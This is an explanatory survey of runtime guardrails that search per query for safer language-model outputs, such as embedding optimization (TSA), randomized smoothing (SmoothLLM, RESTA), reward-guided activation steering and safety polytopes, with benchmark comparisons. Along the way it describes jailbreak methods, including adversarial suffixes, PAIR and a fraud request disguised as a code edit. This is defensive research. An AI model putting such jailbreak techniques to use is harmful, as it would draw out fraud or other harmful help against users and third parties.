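# Runtime guardrails that optimize each response against a safety score

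## What it means to optimize a response for safety at run time

A guardrail is a safety mechanism that developers put around a trained language model to run while the model is in use. Most guardrails read a request or a response and either let it through or replace it with a refusal. A smaller, newer group searches for a safer response to each query. These guardrails change something in how the model produces its answer, measure how harmful the result looks, and repeat until the measurement is acceptable. This process is per-query optimization, and the measurement it tries to improve is the safety score. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

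A test case from *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. The user asks for improvements to some Python code, and a comment in the code describes a fraudulent online store that steals customers' credit card details. Current models mostly refuse plain requests for help with fraud, but Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with this one, which looks like a routine code edit. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse.

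One kind of guardrail is a filter. A classifier reads the request, and the response as it is generated, and estimates the chance that the exchange is harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the filter cuts off the exchange and the user gets a stock refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind at Anthropic, aimed at questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Blocking can therefore work very well, at least in a narrow domain, and more elaborate methods should be judged against it.

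A second system uses a fixed steering vector, a list of numbers that it adds to the model's internal state as the model processes text, to push the model toward refusing. The fraud request now gets a refusal. But the vector is the same for every query, so it also pushes the model toward refusing somebody who asks how to wrap a present.

The third system has the model draft an answer to the fraud request and sends the draft to a harm classifier, which gives it a high score. The system then slightly alters the numbers that represent the prompt, has the model answer again, and finds which alterations lower the score. After a round or two, the score is under the limit and the user sees the latest answer, which could be a refusal or code for an ordinary shop checkout. The first draft for the question about the present already scores near zero, so the system returns it unchanged.

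### From prompt to response

A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly a hundred thousand. It looks up each token in a table to get a vector, called the token's embedding. The embeddings of a prompt are stacked into a matrix with one row per token, and the model computes on this matrix, using the tokens only to select its rows.

The matrix then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the vector at each position into a new one, mixing in information from earlier positions. The vectors at an inner layer are called hidden activations, or hidden states. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the activation at the latest token carries information about the question and everything the model has answered so far. A small classifier can therefore check that activation for signs of harm instead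 of checking the finished text.

The model's last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks a token, either by sampling or by taking the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A long response takes hundreds of these steps.

A guardrail can change the embeddings, the hidden activations, the choice of tokens, or the complete response after the model has written it. The part it changes is called its control variable. Which control variable a guardrail can use depends partly on access to the model. Changing embeddings or activations requires a copy of the model that exposes them, which most commercial services don't provide, but anyone who can send a query twice can choose between two responses.

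### The general form

One formula covers all of these. For an input x, the guardrail chooses z to minimize

S(f(x, z)) + k·D(z, z0)

Here f is the model, and f(x, z) is what it produces from x when the control variable has the value z. This is usually the response text, but in some designs it is an intermediate activation. S is the safety score, where lower is safer. (Control theorists usually use the opposite sign, with positive values safe.) z0 is the unmodified value of z, such as the prompt's original embeddings. D is a penalty that grows as z moves away from z0, and k is the weight on that penalty.

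The second term matters because a low harm score doesn't make an output useful. A blank, a string of gibberish, and the same polite refusal to every question all have very low harm scores. If k is zero, nothing in the formula favors a good answer over these, and if k is very large, z never moves. D is only a proxy for usefulness. The hope is that a model whose behavior changes only slightly will still answer the question, but how far that holds has to be tested.

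Few systems use the formula literally. Some fix a limit on S and look for the nearest z that meets it. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier activation-steering method, SaP, this way. When a classifier marks an activation h as unsafe, SaP finds the h* that minimizes ‖h − h*‖ while satisfying the safety constraints. Other systems fix a limit on D. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) lowers the harm score while keeping the prompt's embeddings within a set angle of the originals. On well-behaved problems these versions are close to interchangeable, since each limit corresponds to some value of k. But a hard limit on S can force a large and damaging move, while a hard limit on D can leave the answer harmful. The latter may have happened with Gemma 3-1B, the smallest model Saglam and Kalogerias tried, where 59 of 2,000 jailbreak prompts still drew flagged answers after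 the search. They suggest that the permitted range may have contained no harmless direction, or that the model's safety training was insufficient.

### The five parts

The formula does not specify when or how to search. A working guardrail needs a trigger to start the search, a score, a control variable z, an optimizer to propose the next value of z, and a stopping rule.

In Saglam and Kalogerias's system, the score comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, a public classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm. The system uses the highest rating, so an answer counts as safe only if it scores low in every category. The control variable is the matrix of prompt embeddings. The optimizer makes small random changes to the matrix, measures how the score changes, and moves the matrix in the direction that lowers the score. It stops when the score falls below 0.1, or after ten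 rounds. Saglam and Kalogerias describe the method as unconditional, and nothing in it classifies the prompt, but the first scoring is in effect a trigger, because a draft that already scores below 0.1 needs no search. On Llama 3.1-8B, only 218 of 2,000 jailbreak prompts triggered the search, and afterwards the API flagged none of the answers.

Designers can swap these parts fairly freely. Tran and colleagues check a learned constraint at each token and intervene only where the activation violates it. Their optimizer is a formula that computes the corrected activation in one step, so it needs no stopping rule. In best-of-N, where a system samples N complete responses and returns the one with the best score, the optimizer is repeated sampling and the stopping rule is the number N. A weak part can make the others ineffective. If the trigger misses a jailbreak, the search never begins, and if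 some harmful answers score as safe, a better optimizer may only find them faster.

### Nearby methods that do not search per query

Training-time mitigations change a model's weights before deployment, and nearly every model in these experiments has already undergone some. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model is trained on these comparisons to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to raise the predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

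Developers can also optimize a guardrail once, offline. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) combined four optional safety paragraphs in the system prompt of the open model Mistral-7B with three filter settings, and scored the resulting 48 configurations on attacks, harmless requests and speed. The search has an explicit objective, but it ends before deployment, so every later query gets the winning configuration whether or not it suits that query. The results were modest. The bare model gave harmful answers to 98% of the jailbreak prompts, and the filter alone reduced that to about 90%.

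Fixed steering belongs here too. It changes an activation h to h′ = h + λr, where r is the refusal vector and λ its strength. Developers compute r once, by averaging the activations on prompts the model refused and subtracting the average on prompts it answered. AlphaSteer is a borderline case. It replaces r with Δh, where Δ is a matrix that its developers fit in advance so that Δh is near zero for harmless prompts and near r for malicious ones. The steering then depends on the query, but the system neither searches nor checks whether the result is safer. The difference from *Barrier Steering* is admittedly small, since its correction is also a one-shot formula, but that formula solves a minimization problem for the particular activation, using the safety score at that point.

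A model can also use more computation on a query by reasoning at length before it answers, and it may reason about whether the request is safe. This reasoning has no explicit safety score or threshold to meet, so any gain in safety depends on what the model learned in training. If a developer adds a scorer that picks among several reasoned answers, the method becomes best-of-N.

### Measures and benchmarks

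Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful response. Some papers report the complement, the defense success rate. The standard text prompts come from two collections, HarmBench and WildJailbreak. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model will carry out any of 510 harmful behaviors, from cybercrime to copyright violation, 400 of which involve only text. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which tests models on both harmful and harmless requests written with tactics from real users' jailbreaks.

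Results depend heavily on how harm is judged. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the generated answer alone could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% under the keyword-matching judges then in use, and they settled on 512 tokens. Saglam and Kalogerias generate 128, arguing that any harmful passage within that window is enough to trigger the classifier. HarmBench also warns against evaluating a method on the metric it optimizes, but Saglam and Kalogerias use the Moderation API both to guide the search and to grade the results. Their zero flagged answers on Llama show that the optimizer reached its target, which is weaker evidence than a zero from an independent judge.

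Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures it with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process, alongside 200 unsafe prompts.

Utility benchmarks measure whether the model can still do ordinary work. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, but it is dated. Leading models consistently score above 90% on it, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found contamination, the presence of test questions in training material, in 13.8% of a sample. Neither problem invalidates a comparison between a model with a guardrail and the same model without it.

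Latency is the time a user waits, including any time the guardrail adds. Abdulkadir's filter added about a tenth of a second to generations that took around eight seconds.

These numbers mean little on their own. When Sheng and colleagues added a plain refusal vector to Llama 3.1-8B, as a comparison for their own method, AlphaSteer, the average defense success rate against seven kinds of jailbreak rose from 48% to 100%. But the model's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 92.4% to 4%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. AlphaSteer stopped about 92% of the attacks and kept compliance at 91.2%.

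### Origins

The oldest idea behind these guardrails comes from control theory. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, engineers who cannot fully verify a complicated controller put a safety filter between it and the machine. The filter monitors the machine's state and intervenes when necessary. Some filters switch to a backup controller. According to Wang, Cohen and colleagues' *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), others, including those that use control barrier functions, solve a small optimization problem at every cycle to find the safe control closest to the proposed one. This problem has the same general form, with the proposed control as z0.

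In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply this thinking to AI agents. They give probably the best argument for correcting an output instead of blocking it, which is that refusing is not always safe. An agent that refuses to steer a car away from an obstacle causes a crash. The argument is weaker for chatbots, where a refusal usually just delays the user. The mathematics also applies only partly to text. A control engineer can often write down the equations of motion and define a collision exactly, but a text guardrail has to learn what counts as harm from labelled examples. Tran and colleagues therefore make their guarantees conditional on the learned constraint capturing the intended one.

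A second line of work, input purification, comes from image classification. An optimizer alters each image before it reaches the classifier, to remove changes an attacker may have made. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined this approach and a related one that adapts the model's parameters or activations. They found that none of the nine defenses they tested improved significantly on static ones.

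The third line is reward-guided text generation. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) cites Plug and Play Language Models, GeDi, DExperts and ARGS, which all steer a model's writing toward a desired property as it generates. Token-level methods add a reward signal at each step, as *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes current techniques more generally as a search for outputs that maximize a learned reward while the base model stays frozen. Replacing the reward with a harm score and reversing the sign turns this search into the same minimization. Saglam and Kalogerias started close to this tradition. They first optimized embeddings to reduce profanity in models that simply continue a text, and later tried the method on chat models that have learned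 to refuse.

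## Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

A guardrail can change a prompt's embeddings without changing the user's words. The main example is Test-Time Safety Alignment (TSA), which Saglam and Kalogerias published in April 2026.

### One query, step by step

Suppose someone sends Llama 3.1-8B a jailbreak of 142 tokens, the average length of the adversarial prompts in the TSA tests. Llama turns each token into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so the prompt becomes a matrix X of about 580,000 numbers, and TSA can change any of them.

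1. The model answers X with up to 128 tokens. The temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, is 0.1, so it nearly always takes the most likely one.
2. The Moderation API rates the answer, and TSA keeps the highest of the 13 ratings. If the answer gets 0.60 for illicit advice, 0.12 for violence and less for everything else, its score is 0.60.
3. TSA saves X if this is the best score so far. If the score is below 0.1, the search ends here.
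4. Otherwise TSA makes eight copies of X, adds different random noise to each, has the model answer all eight, and scores the answers.
5. From these scores it estimates which direction lowers the score, and moves X a fixed distance that way.
6. If X now points too far away from the original prompt (a cosine similarity below 0.2), TSA moves it back to that limit.
7. The next round starts again at step 1. After ten rounds TSA gives up and returns the best matrix it has saved.

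The score rates the text of the answer, regardless of whether the model complied. A refusal that repeats the harmful request can score high, and a detailed but harmless answer scores low. TSA uses the eight noisy answers only as measurements. The user never sees them, even if one scores 0.02, because TSA moves X and has the model answer again.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The gradient of a function is the direction in which it rises fastest, so a step the opposite way lowers it. Developers normally compute gradients by working backward through a network. That is expensive for a large language model, and impossible for the Moderation API, which returns only scores. TSA uses zeroth-order estimation instead, which needs nothing except the function's values. Write Φ(X) for the score of the model's answer to X. Let each U_i be a matrix of the same shape as X, filled with independent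 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and let μ set the scale of the noise. With N noisy copies, the estimate is

g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ] U_i

Each fraction is the slope of the score along one random direction. If Φ(X) = 0.60, μ = 0.05, and two noisy copies score 0.50 and 0.66, the slopes are −0.10/0.05 = −2 and 0.06/0.05 = 1.2. Multiplying each slope by its direction and averaging gives g = −U_1 + 0.6U_2. TSA subtracts g, so the prompt moves toward U_1, which lowered the score, and away from U_2, which raised it.

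Before taking the step, TSA divides g by its length and multiplies by a fixed step size η. Two random matrices this large are almost exactly perpendicular and equally long, so the step in the example covers about 0.86η along U_1 and 0.51η against U_2. Normalizing keeps the steps from becoming erratic, but it discards the overall size of the score changes, so changes of −0.0010 and +0.0006 would produce the same step as −0.10 and +0.06.

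The formula recovers the gradient by averaging. If the score is smooth and its gradient is v, the slope along U is the dot product v·U. Multiplying U by that slope and averaging over many random U gives v, because the components perpendicular to v cancel out. With finite noise, the formula estimates the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average of Φ over noisy copies of X. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny worked out the theory in 2017.

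Smoothing matters because the score changes roughly in steps when the temperature is near zero. Most small changes to the embeddings leave the answer as it was, but some flip a token, and the rest of the text changes with it. The score therefore has no useful slope, but its average over noisy copies of the embeddings does. A larger μ smooths the score more and gives steadier estimates, while a smaller μ stays closer to the real score but gives noisier ones.

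Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that their error bound assumes a smooth score, which nobody can verify from scores alone, and that taking the maximum over 13 categories breaks this assumption. In their runs, the highest-scoring category stayed the same throughout each search, so the maximum behaved like a single category's rating. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026), which optimizes embeddings to help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, notes that the safety setting has the advantage of a noise-free score from an external provider. The model's own sampling can still add noise.

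### Results on five models

Saglam and Kalogerias tested five chat models with 1 to 20 billion weights on 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 400 direct harmful requests from HarmBench. They counted the prompts whose answers the API flagged as harmful. The rounds column shows the average over only the jailbreak prompts that entered the search.

| Model | Jailbreaks flagged, before → after | Average rounds | Direct requests flagged, before → after |
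|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 1.2 | 16 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 2.1 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 1.0 | 17 → 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 126 → 0 | 1.8 | 8 → 0 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 → 59 | 5.7 | 42 → 14 |

Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the pattern to the quality of each model's safety training, which they say TSA amplifies but doesn't fully replace. Model size doesn't explain the pattern well, since Llama needed fewer rounds than the larger Qwen3.

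TSA did not raise any model's average harm score on 210 harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. This is weak evidence that the answers stayed useful, since needless refusals also get low harm scores. TSA returns most harmless answers unchanged, but it reworks some acceptable ones. For example, the API flagged none of GPT-OSS-20B's answers to these prompts, yet the highest score among them fell from 0.270 to 0.097. The evaluation did not measure whether the changed answers were helpful or were refusals.

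### SmoothLLM and RESTA

Saglam and Kalogerias compared TSA with three other defenses on Llama 3.1-8B, using the 2,000 jailbreaks. With no defense, the API flagged answers to 218 prompts. It flagged answers to 199 with RESTA, 122 with SmoothLLM, 85 with AdaSteer and none with TSA. AdaSteer steers hidden activations. SmoothLLM and RESTA are more similar to TSA because both make random changes to the prompt, but neither uses a score to choose the direction of the change.

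*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) mainly addresses adversarial suffixes, strings of odd characters that an optimizer appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. The paper found that changing a tenth of their characters could bring the attack success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns a random answer from the majority group.

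The vote amplifies whatever most of the copies do. If each of ten copies independently defeats the attack with probability 0.8, the chance of a safe result is 99% (a tie counts as safe). With a probability of 0.3, the chance drops to 15%. Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee from this calculation by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable". *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) restates this condition as requiring the jailbreak to fail for every suffix that differs from the original in at least k characters. A jailbreak written in ordinary prose lacks this weakness, because both people and language models can usually follow a story with a tenth of its letters wrong.

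Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, added noise to the prompt's embeddings instead of its characters, hoping to preserve more of its meaning. Their method, RESTA, makes ten noisy copies of the user's part of the prompt and runs the model on all of them in parallel. At each step, the model predicts a next token for each copy, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to all of them, without measuring harm at any point in the procedure. After 20 tokens, it drops the noisy copies and finishes the answer from the clean prompt. It can switch this early because a response that opens with a refusal usually continues to refuse.

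Hase and colleagues tested both methods on Vicuna-13B, an older open model. RESTA cut the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, from 94% to 9%, and SmoothLLM cut it to 7%. RESTA did far less damage to ordinary answers. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where another model compares its answers with reference answers, fell from 61.5% to 57.7% with RESTA and to 27.8% with SmoothLLM. Both methods were less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes the jailbreak in natural language. PAIR succeeded 84% of the time with no defense, 66% with SmoothLLM, and 50% with RESTA using light noise. Heavier noise in RESTA reduced PAIR's success rate to 30% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 50.3%.

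WildJailbreak's prompts are much more like PAIR's than like GCG's, so the comparison with TSA tested SmoothLLM and RESTA on the kind of attack they handle worst. TSA also had an advantage because it searched with the same API that graded every method. Saglam and Kalogerias gave RESTA equal noise in all directions, whereas Hase and colleagues got a better trade-off against PAIR with noise only along each embedding's own direction. A better-tuned RESTA might have done better than 199, though it seems very unlikely that it would have come near zero.

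### Same tokens, different behavior

After each search, Saglam and Kalogerias converted the changed embeddings back into text by taking the token nearest to each vector. They recovered the original prompt every time. They call the change "sub-lexical", meaning below the level of words.

A vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens occupies only scattered points in a space with at least 1,152 dimensions, so each token has an enormous region around it in which it is the nearest one. A typed prompt can only use the tokens' own vectors, but the layers above compute on whatever vector they receive. Another vector in the same region is a different input, and the difference carries through every layer and can change the answer.

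This account seems right, but recovering the same tokens is very weak evidence that the change was small. In *LLaCO*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same geometry to build language models that generate text by removing noise. Across eight pretrained models, they found that more than 94% of token pairs had nearly perpendicular embeddings. They also added random noise to embeddings and matched the results to tokens by angle. Half the tokens were still matched to themselves when the noise was about 14 times as long as the embedding.

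TSA's limit on drift is loose by the same measure. A cosine similarity of 0.2 is an angle of 78 degrees, and a change perpendicular to the original prompt reaches that angle only when it is 4.9 times as long as the prompt's matrix. Most tokens would still decode correctly at that distance, so neither the decoding test nor the limit shows that the altered prompt still means the same thing to the model. RESTA's results on Vicuna show that random noise in embedding space also changes a model's behavior. The geometry explains how TSA can work, but not whether the direction of the change matters.

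### The detoxification method behind TSA

TSA grew out of TIDE, a method that *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) introduced in February. TIDE works on base models, which have had no safety training. The model continues the prompt for 20 tokens, and the Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google and its unit Jigsaw, rates the continuation from 0 to 1. TIDE uses the same gradient estimate and normalized step as TSA, and stops once the score is below 0.5.

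The main test of TIDE used 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, with three continuations each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3% for GPT-2 Large, and from 61.7% to 6.0% for the base version of Llama 3.1-8B. Llama's text also became less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, rose from 3.54 to 5.21. RAD, a competing method that uses a learned reward to steer the choice of tokens, did nearly as well on Llama at almost the same perplexity. The most toxic continuation per prompt scored 0.194 on average with RAD and 0.184 with TIDE. When a different toxicity scorer graded the same texts, the averages were 0.127 for RAD and 0.123 for TIDE. TIDE's lead was much clearer on Qwen3-4B, where it averaged 0.091 on the second scorer, against 0.237 for RAD.

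Only TIDE directly examines the limit on how far the embeddings can drift. When Saglam and Kalogerias required them to stay closer to the originals, the text became more fluent and more toxic.

The toxicity of a continuation can fall gradually as the wording gets milder, but a chat model mostly either refuses or complies, so its scores cluster near two values. Saglam and Kalogerias thought the method might not carry over to chat models. It could still work because the score is smoothed over noisy copies of the prompt. If a compliant answer scores about 0.8 and a refusal about 0, the smoothed score is roughly 0.8 times the share of noisy copies that comply. Gradient descent on that score then moves toward prompts with more refusals nearby, provided some of the noisy copies already refuse.

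For the new target, TSA replaces TIDE's profanity-oriented scorer with the Moderation API, which can recognize polite instructions for a crime, and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. TSA also checks the original answer before changing any embeddings, whereas TIDE changes them before its first check and so alters every prompt. Checking first suits chat models, whose answers are mostly fine already.

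The chat version of Llama 3.1-8B needed 1.0 rounds on average, compared with 3.15 for the base version, even though the chat version's task was supposedly harder. The prompts and scorers differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that a model trained to refuse would be easier to steer toward a refusal.

Both main experiments ran at a temperature of 0.1. To make TIDE work at 1.0, where answers vary much more, Saglam and Kalogerias averaged eight continuations for every score, or 72 per round. They report no such test for TSA.

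### Gradient or retries?

TSA may succeed because the gradient points toward safer answers, or merely because the search keeps trying slightly different prompts until one passes. Several of its results make the second explanation plausible.

In their sensitivity tests, Saglam and Kalogerias varied the number of noisy copies from 1 to 32, and it made almost no difference on Llama. With one copy, g is U_1 times a number, and normalizing removes everything about that number except its sign. TSA then picks a random direction in a space of 580,000 dimensions and uses the score only to decide whether to go forward or backward. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that the direction need not be especially precise, but it may also be that the direction hardly matters.

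The step sizes point the same way. For a 142-token prompt with Llama's settings (μ = 0.1, η = 1.3), the noise in each copy moves the matrix by about 76 units, and the step that follows moves it by 1.3, if g's length is taken over the whole matrix. On a smooth score, a step that short, in a direction estimated from eight samples, would achieve about a twentieth of the change that a typical noisy copy produces. No score can change by more than 1, so the step should gain around 0.05 at best. That won't bring 0.60 below 0.1, yet Llama usually got there in a single step. Its score probably falls off a cliff somewhere very near these prompts, and close enough to a cliff almost any nudge might do. (The mismatch is much smaller for GPT-OSS-20B, where μ is 0.01.)

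The noise can also leave g with no directional information. If it garbles the request and all eight copies score 0.05, every slope is the same negative number. The vector g is then proportional to minus the sum of the U_i, so the "descent" is a full-length step in a random direction.

RESTA provides the best evidence that the gradient matters, but its vote is a much harder test than a retry. In the Llama comparison, RESTA used noise with a scale of 0.08, close to TSA's 0.1, and still left 199 prompts flagged. If random changes alone turned most harmful answers into refusals, most of RESTA's noisy copies should have refused, and so should the vote. But if each copy has only a 30% chance of producing a safe answer, ten copies give a safe majority 15% of the time and at least one safe answer 97% of the time. RESTA also adds noise to prompts the model was already refusing, which may make it comply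 with some of them, while TSA leaves safe answers alone and keeps its best result.

Gemma was more sensitive to the settings than Llama, and Saglam and Kalogerias report that using more noisy copies helps slightly with Gemma. Since the step's length is fixed, extra copies can help only by improving its direction.

Replacing g with a random matrix of the same length, while keeping the ten rounds and the stopping rule, could settle whether the gradient is responsible. A simpler control would have the model answer the unchanged prompt again, since its answer can vary even at a temperature of 0.1. Another would return the safest of the eight noisy answers that TSA already generates. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* includes none of these controls in its main experiments or appendices. The zeros in the table are good evidence that the whole procedure reaches its target, but without these controls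 they don't show well that the gradient is the reason. On Llama, retries near a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe answers probably account for much of the gain, while the gradient's direction seems to matter more on Gemma.

If random steps work as well as gradient steps, a developer can skip computing the gradient, which requires eight extra answers per round. If asking again with the original prompt works as well, the guardrail doesn't need access to the embeddings and would work on models that companies offer only through an API.

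## Moving hidden activations into a safe region

TSA can score only complete answers. A guardrail that changes hidden activations can act sooner, because a small network can score the activation at the latest token and the guardrail can correct that activation before the model generates the next token. But the network then has the harder task of predicting how safe the answer will be before the model has finished writing it.

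### Predicting the reward of an unfinished answer

RE-Control, which Lingkai Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets its score from a value function, a small network that predicts the finished answer's reward from the current activation. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) describes the network's training, in which a reward model rates complete answers and the network learns to output each answer's rating at its last token. At every earlier token, the network learns to match its own output for the next token, so the rating spreads backward from the end of the answer to its beginning.

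In use, RE-Control adds a correction u to the activation s at each token and improves u by gradient ascent:

u ← u + a∇V(s + u)

Here a is the step size. V has only three layers and the developer owns it, so the exact gradient takes little compute and TSA's noisy copies are unnecessary. Ashrafi and colleagues took 100 steps per token. Nothing in the formula penalizes distance, so only the step size and the number of steps limit how far the activation moves. When Ashrafi and colleagues raised either past their chosen setting, the average reward fell, probably because V was trained only on activations that the model produces naturally and its gradient is unreliable for others.

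Pref-CTRL keeps this search but trains V differently. Preference datasets pair a preferred answer with a rejected one, but RE-Control learns from each rating separately. Pref-CTRL adds a training term that pushes V higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, and another that keeps V for the model's own answer close to V for the preferred one. The gains are small. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 preferred the answers of a steered 8-billion-parameter model to the human-chosen ones 73.6% of the time, up from 73.1% with RE-Control. On a separate dataset of harmful questions, win rates rose by two points. CAST, a simpler method that adds a fixed steering vector only when a classifier detects a problem, scored higher on HH-RLHF, at 74.7%.

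Training V also takes a lot of data. Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts, according to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), which presents AISP, a method that needs no value function. AISP adds random vectors to the pre-logits, the activations that the model's final layer turns into token scores. It generates 32 complete answers with different random vectors, has a reward model rate them, and averages the vectors with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. If three answers have rewards of −2, −3 and −4 and the weighting has a temperature of 1, the first round's weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The average becomes the center of the next round's random vectors. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the highest-rated answer from any round. With a single round and a temperature near zero, all the weight goes to the top answer, and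 the method reduces to best-of-N.

On SHP, a dataset of questions and answers from Reddit, AISP raised Llama-3-8B's average reward to −1.39, compared with −2.38 for best-of-N and −9.28 for RE-Control. RE-Control is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it generates one answer, while the other two methods each generate 1,024. AISP's advantage over best-of-N was smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers. GPT-4 preferred AISP's answer in 51.3% of comparisons on SHP and best-of-N's in 42.0%, and on HH-RLHF the two tied at 41.0%.

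AISP limits the length of its steering vectors, but length is a poor measure of how much an answer changes. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead penalize the change in token probabilities. A steering vector u changes the token scores by Wu, where W is the matrix of the model's final layer. The penalty is half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. Raising the score of a token with probability 0.5 by one unit gives a variance of 0.25. The same change to a token with probability 0.001 gives about 0.001, since the model almost never picks that token. Raising every score equally adds no penalty because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

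The penalty works as intended. On 100 SHP prompts with a 1.2-billion-weight model, the method, MISVO, had an average reward of 9.60, compared with 9.28 for AISP and 8.89 for best-of-N. Its token probabilities diverged from the original model's by 47.5 units, compared with 303.9 for AISP. When Entesari and colleagues penalized the vectors' length instead, the reward fell below best-of-N's, but they tried this penalty in only one configuration. They also caution that on SHP the same reward model guided the search and scored the results.

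These experiments measured rewards and judges' preferences but did not test jailbreaks. The methods also push every answer toward a higher reward, even if nothing was wrong with it. A safety guardrail mostly needs to leave answers unchanged and intervene when one goes wrong, which calls for a limit rather than a reward to maximize.

### SaP: a region with flat sides

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn such a limit as the boundary of a polytope, a region with flat faces. They call the method SaP, for Safety Polytope. The plane of each face divides the space in two, and the safe region is where the safe sides of all the faces overlap. An activation is on the safe side of face k if φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k, where φ_k sets the face's direction and ξ_k its position. The vector f re-encodes the activation as 16,384 numbers, most of which training pushes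 toward zero. On Ministral-8B, seven kinds of attack succeeded 51.5% of the time against SaP without this encoding and 1.7% with it.

To fit the polytope's faces, Chen and colleagues ran each model on attack prompts, labelled every response safe or unsafe, and gave each token's activation the label of its response. Training adds a penalty for every face that a safe activation crosses and for every unsafe activation that stays inside the polytope. No face is assigned a kind of harm to detect, but some specialize. In a polytope trained on a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm, one face reacted mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. About 30 faces were enough, and adding more helped little.

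At each token, SaP checks the inequalities. If the activation h breaks any of them, SaP looks for the nearest activation that satisfies them all:

minimize ‖h − h*‖ over h*, subject to φ_k·f(h*) ≤ ξ_k for every k

If the only constraint were that the first coordinate be at most 1, the activation (1.4, 0.2) would move to (1.0, 0.2). SaP's safe region has 30 faces, and activations pass through an encoder before they are checked against it, so the nearest safe point can't be calculated so directly. SaP instead takes 100 gradient steps to reduce the sum of the constraint violations and the distance from the original activation. The result is approximate and may still lie slightly outside the safe region.

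Chen and colleagues report that SaP lowered the average success rate across nine attacks from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B and from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B. On Qwen2-1.5B, the rate fell from 27.57% to 11.81%, and one adaptive attack accounted for nearly all of the remainder. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.1 points on all three models.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP can make the model's output incoherent under many of the attacks, especially on Ministral-8B. Incoherent output scores as safe, so it accounts for some of the fall from 55.77% to 3.25%, but the published figures don't show how much.

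A developer could also use the polytope to block responses instead of steering them. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the next token with "Sorry" whenever an activation fell outside the polytope. On Ministral, blocking kept every attack's success rate below 1%, better than steering, but MMLU accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, evidently because the polytope raises many false alarms on ordinary exam questions. Steering kept accuracy at 63.3% despite the same false alarms. MMLU needs only a single letter per question, so it would miss damage to longer text, but Ministral's grades on MT-Bench, a test of full conversations, didn't fall either. This is good evidence that steering can do less harm to ordinary responses than blocking when the detector is unreliable. On Llama2, where the detector was better, blocking lowered MMLU accuracy by only about a point and worked as well as steering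 against attacks.

### Control barrier functions

BarrierSteer, a method by Tran and colleagues, also uses a safe region, but the region's boundary can curve, and a formula replaces the 100 gradient steps. The formula comes from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep machines within safe limits.

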